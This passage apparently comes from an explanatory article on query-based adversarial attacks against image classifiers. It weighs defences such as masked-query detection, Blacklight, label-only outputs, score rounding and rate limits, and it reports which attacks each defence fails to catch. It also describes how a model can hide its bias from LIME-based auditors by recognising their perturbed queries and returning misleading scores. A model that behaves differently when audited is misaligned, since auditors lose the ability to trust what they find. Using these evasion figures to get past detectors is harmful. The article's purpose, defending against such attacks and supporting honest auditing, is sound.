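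These experiments didn't include images, but masked photographs should be at least as easy to recognise as noisy rows in a table. A service could train a similar classifier and refuse any picture that appears to have been masked. It would probably also refuse some legitimate queries, since cartoons, screenshots and documents with blacked-out text contain flat patches too. A defender would need to measure the false-alarm rate on the pictures the service receives.

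### The conflict with honest auditing

A filter that stops an attacker's LIME queries also stops the same queries from a regulator, a researcher or a customer checking whether the model relies on snow to recognise wolves.

If the service openly refuses a masked picture, the auditor knows that the test has failed and can ask for another kind of access. If it silently returns false scores, the auditor gets a wrong map and may trust it, which is how Slack and colleagues hid their biased model. Li and colleagues considered sending attackers misleading answers, but chose rejection because false answers take more computation and the service might let real ones through by mistake. The risk of misleading auditors is another reason to refuse openly.

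An owner could exempt approved auditors from the filter. But because the owner would know which queries came from an auditor, they could also send those queries to a different model without needing a classifier to recognise them. The auditor would have to check that approved access reaches the same model that ordinary users get, for example by sending some ordinary pictures through both routes. This check wouldn't rule out a system that behaves differently only on masked pictures.

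Auditors can also make their samples look more natural. In *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020) replaced LIME's random noise with a generative network trained to produce realistic records, and used a second network to discard unconvincing ones. They tested the method on three models whose bias was hidden in the way Slack and colleagues describe. The table shows how often each explanation ranked the sensitive feature, such as race or gender, first. In the last column, the model's owner used the auditor's generative network to train the detector.

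| Dataset | Ordinary LIME | Realistic samples | Realistic samples, owner prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 0% | 99.94% | 84.33% |
| Credit | 0% | 60.80% | 28.80% |
| Crime by community | 0% | 7.01% | 6.21% |

Realistic samples exposed the bias almost every time on the first dataset but rarely on the third. But the third has 100 features, and the sensitive one ranked among the top ten in 84% of the method's explanations, compared with 9% of ordinary LIME's. *SHLIME* (2025) also tries to protect LIME from this deception. For images, LILI's inpainting should make individual copies harder to recognise. Such methods help honest auditors, but they would also help an attacker obtain a map despite a filter. The visible parts of the copies would still repeat, and query-history detection relies on that repetition.

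### Restricting what the service returns

Owners can also limit the information in each answer or the number of answers. These restrictions affect the map and the search differently.

| Measure | Step it makes more expensive | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Return labels only | Map and search | No confidence scores |
| Round the scores | Mainly the search | Less precise scores |
| Alter the scores | Mainly a score-based search | Explanations may be distorted |
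| Add noise to each query | Mainly the search | Answers vary, and a few may be wrong |
| Limit the query rate | Map and search | Slower bulk work and audits |
| Withhold explanations | Map | No reasons for decisions |

Returning only labels makes a map harder to compute, but it hinders an attacker's search less than it used to. In Li and colleagues' tests without Blacklight, NES succeeded on 99% of ImageNet pictures with scores but only 20% with labels. SurFree, a newer attack, succeeded on all of them with labels alone, and took fewer queries on average (8,783) than NES with scores (11,201). The two attacks measure perturbation size differently, so the comparison is only approximate. Without scores, users also cannot send uncertain cases to a person or choose their own threshold for acting on a prediction.

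Rounding should disrupt the search more than it disrupts the map. If a service rounds probabilities to two decimal places, most of the tiny changes used in finite differences disappear. A block search can also stall at the start, because a model that is 99.8% confident returns 1.00 until its confidence falls below 99.5%. LIME's masks usually change the probability much more, and a rounding error of at most 0.005 per answer would barely affect a coefficient of 0.4. This is inferred from the size of the changes, and running each step with and without rounding could test it.

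Chen et al. (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, go further and adjust the scores to mislead the attacker's search. On CIFAR-10, their method kept a network's accuracy at 80.59% against 2,500 queries of Square Attack, with pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255. Adversarial training, the best earlier defence in their comparison, kept it at 67.44%. They report no loss of accuracy on ordinary images, and the adjusted scores matched the model's true reliability better than the originals did. Because the method only changes the scores, it shouldn't affect an attacker who uses only the labels.

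Another light defence is to add random noise to every incoming picture. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) found that its strength depends on the size of the defender's noise relative to the changes the attacker uses to probe the model. Faint noise can therefore hide the effect of a small change, but probably not that of blanking out half the picture. More noise would disrupt the explanation map too, but would also cause more errors on legitimate queries.

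Rate limits slow every method in proportion to the queries it needs. At 100 queries a day, a default LIME map takes ten days. An attacker with ten accounts could make one in a day, while an honest auditor with one account would need nearly three years to explain 100 photographs. Limits per account therefore work best on services where accounts are hard to get, such as those that check customers' identities.

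A service that publishes an explanation with each prediction shows attackers which parts of the image influence the model, without any extra queries. If the service withholds the explanation, attackers have to generate their own, but people affected by a decision may need it to challenge the decision. The owner could show a coarse explanation or give it only to the person concerned, although that person could also be an attacker. Saito and colleagues list copying a model and identifying its training data among the aims of attacks on explanation methods, so owners have to consider more than localisation.

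### Maps that need no queries

None of these measures prevents an attacker from taking the map from a reference model or a salient-object detector, since neither requires querying the target. These substitutes for LIME work well when the target relies on the main object.

The search may still be detectable. Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on CIFAR-10 against two attacks that used a substitute model to find a better starting point. These attacks needed fewer queries than usual, about 1,240 and 1,470 on average, but Blacklight still detected all of them. It can't detect an adversarial example that the attacker prepares entirely on another model and submits once, because there is no earlier query to compare it with. Li and colleagues suggest combining Blacklight with adversarial training to cover this case.

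Attacks that need only a few queries are also harder to catch. Li and colleagues simulated a black-box attacker who could estimate gradients as accurately as a white-box one. With PGD, the attack needed about three queries on average, and Blacklight missed 19% of the attempts.
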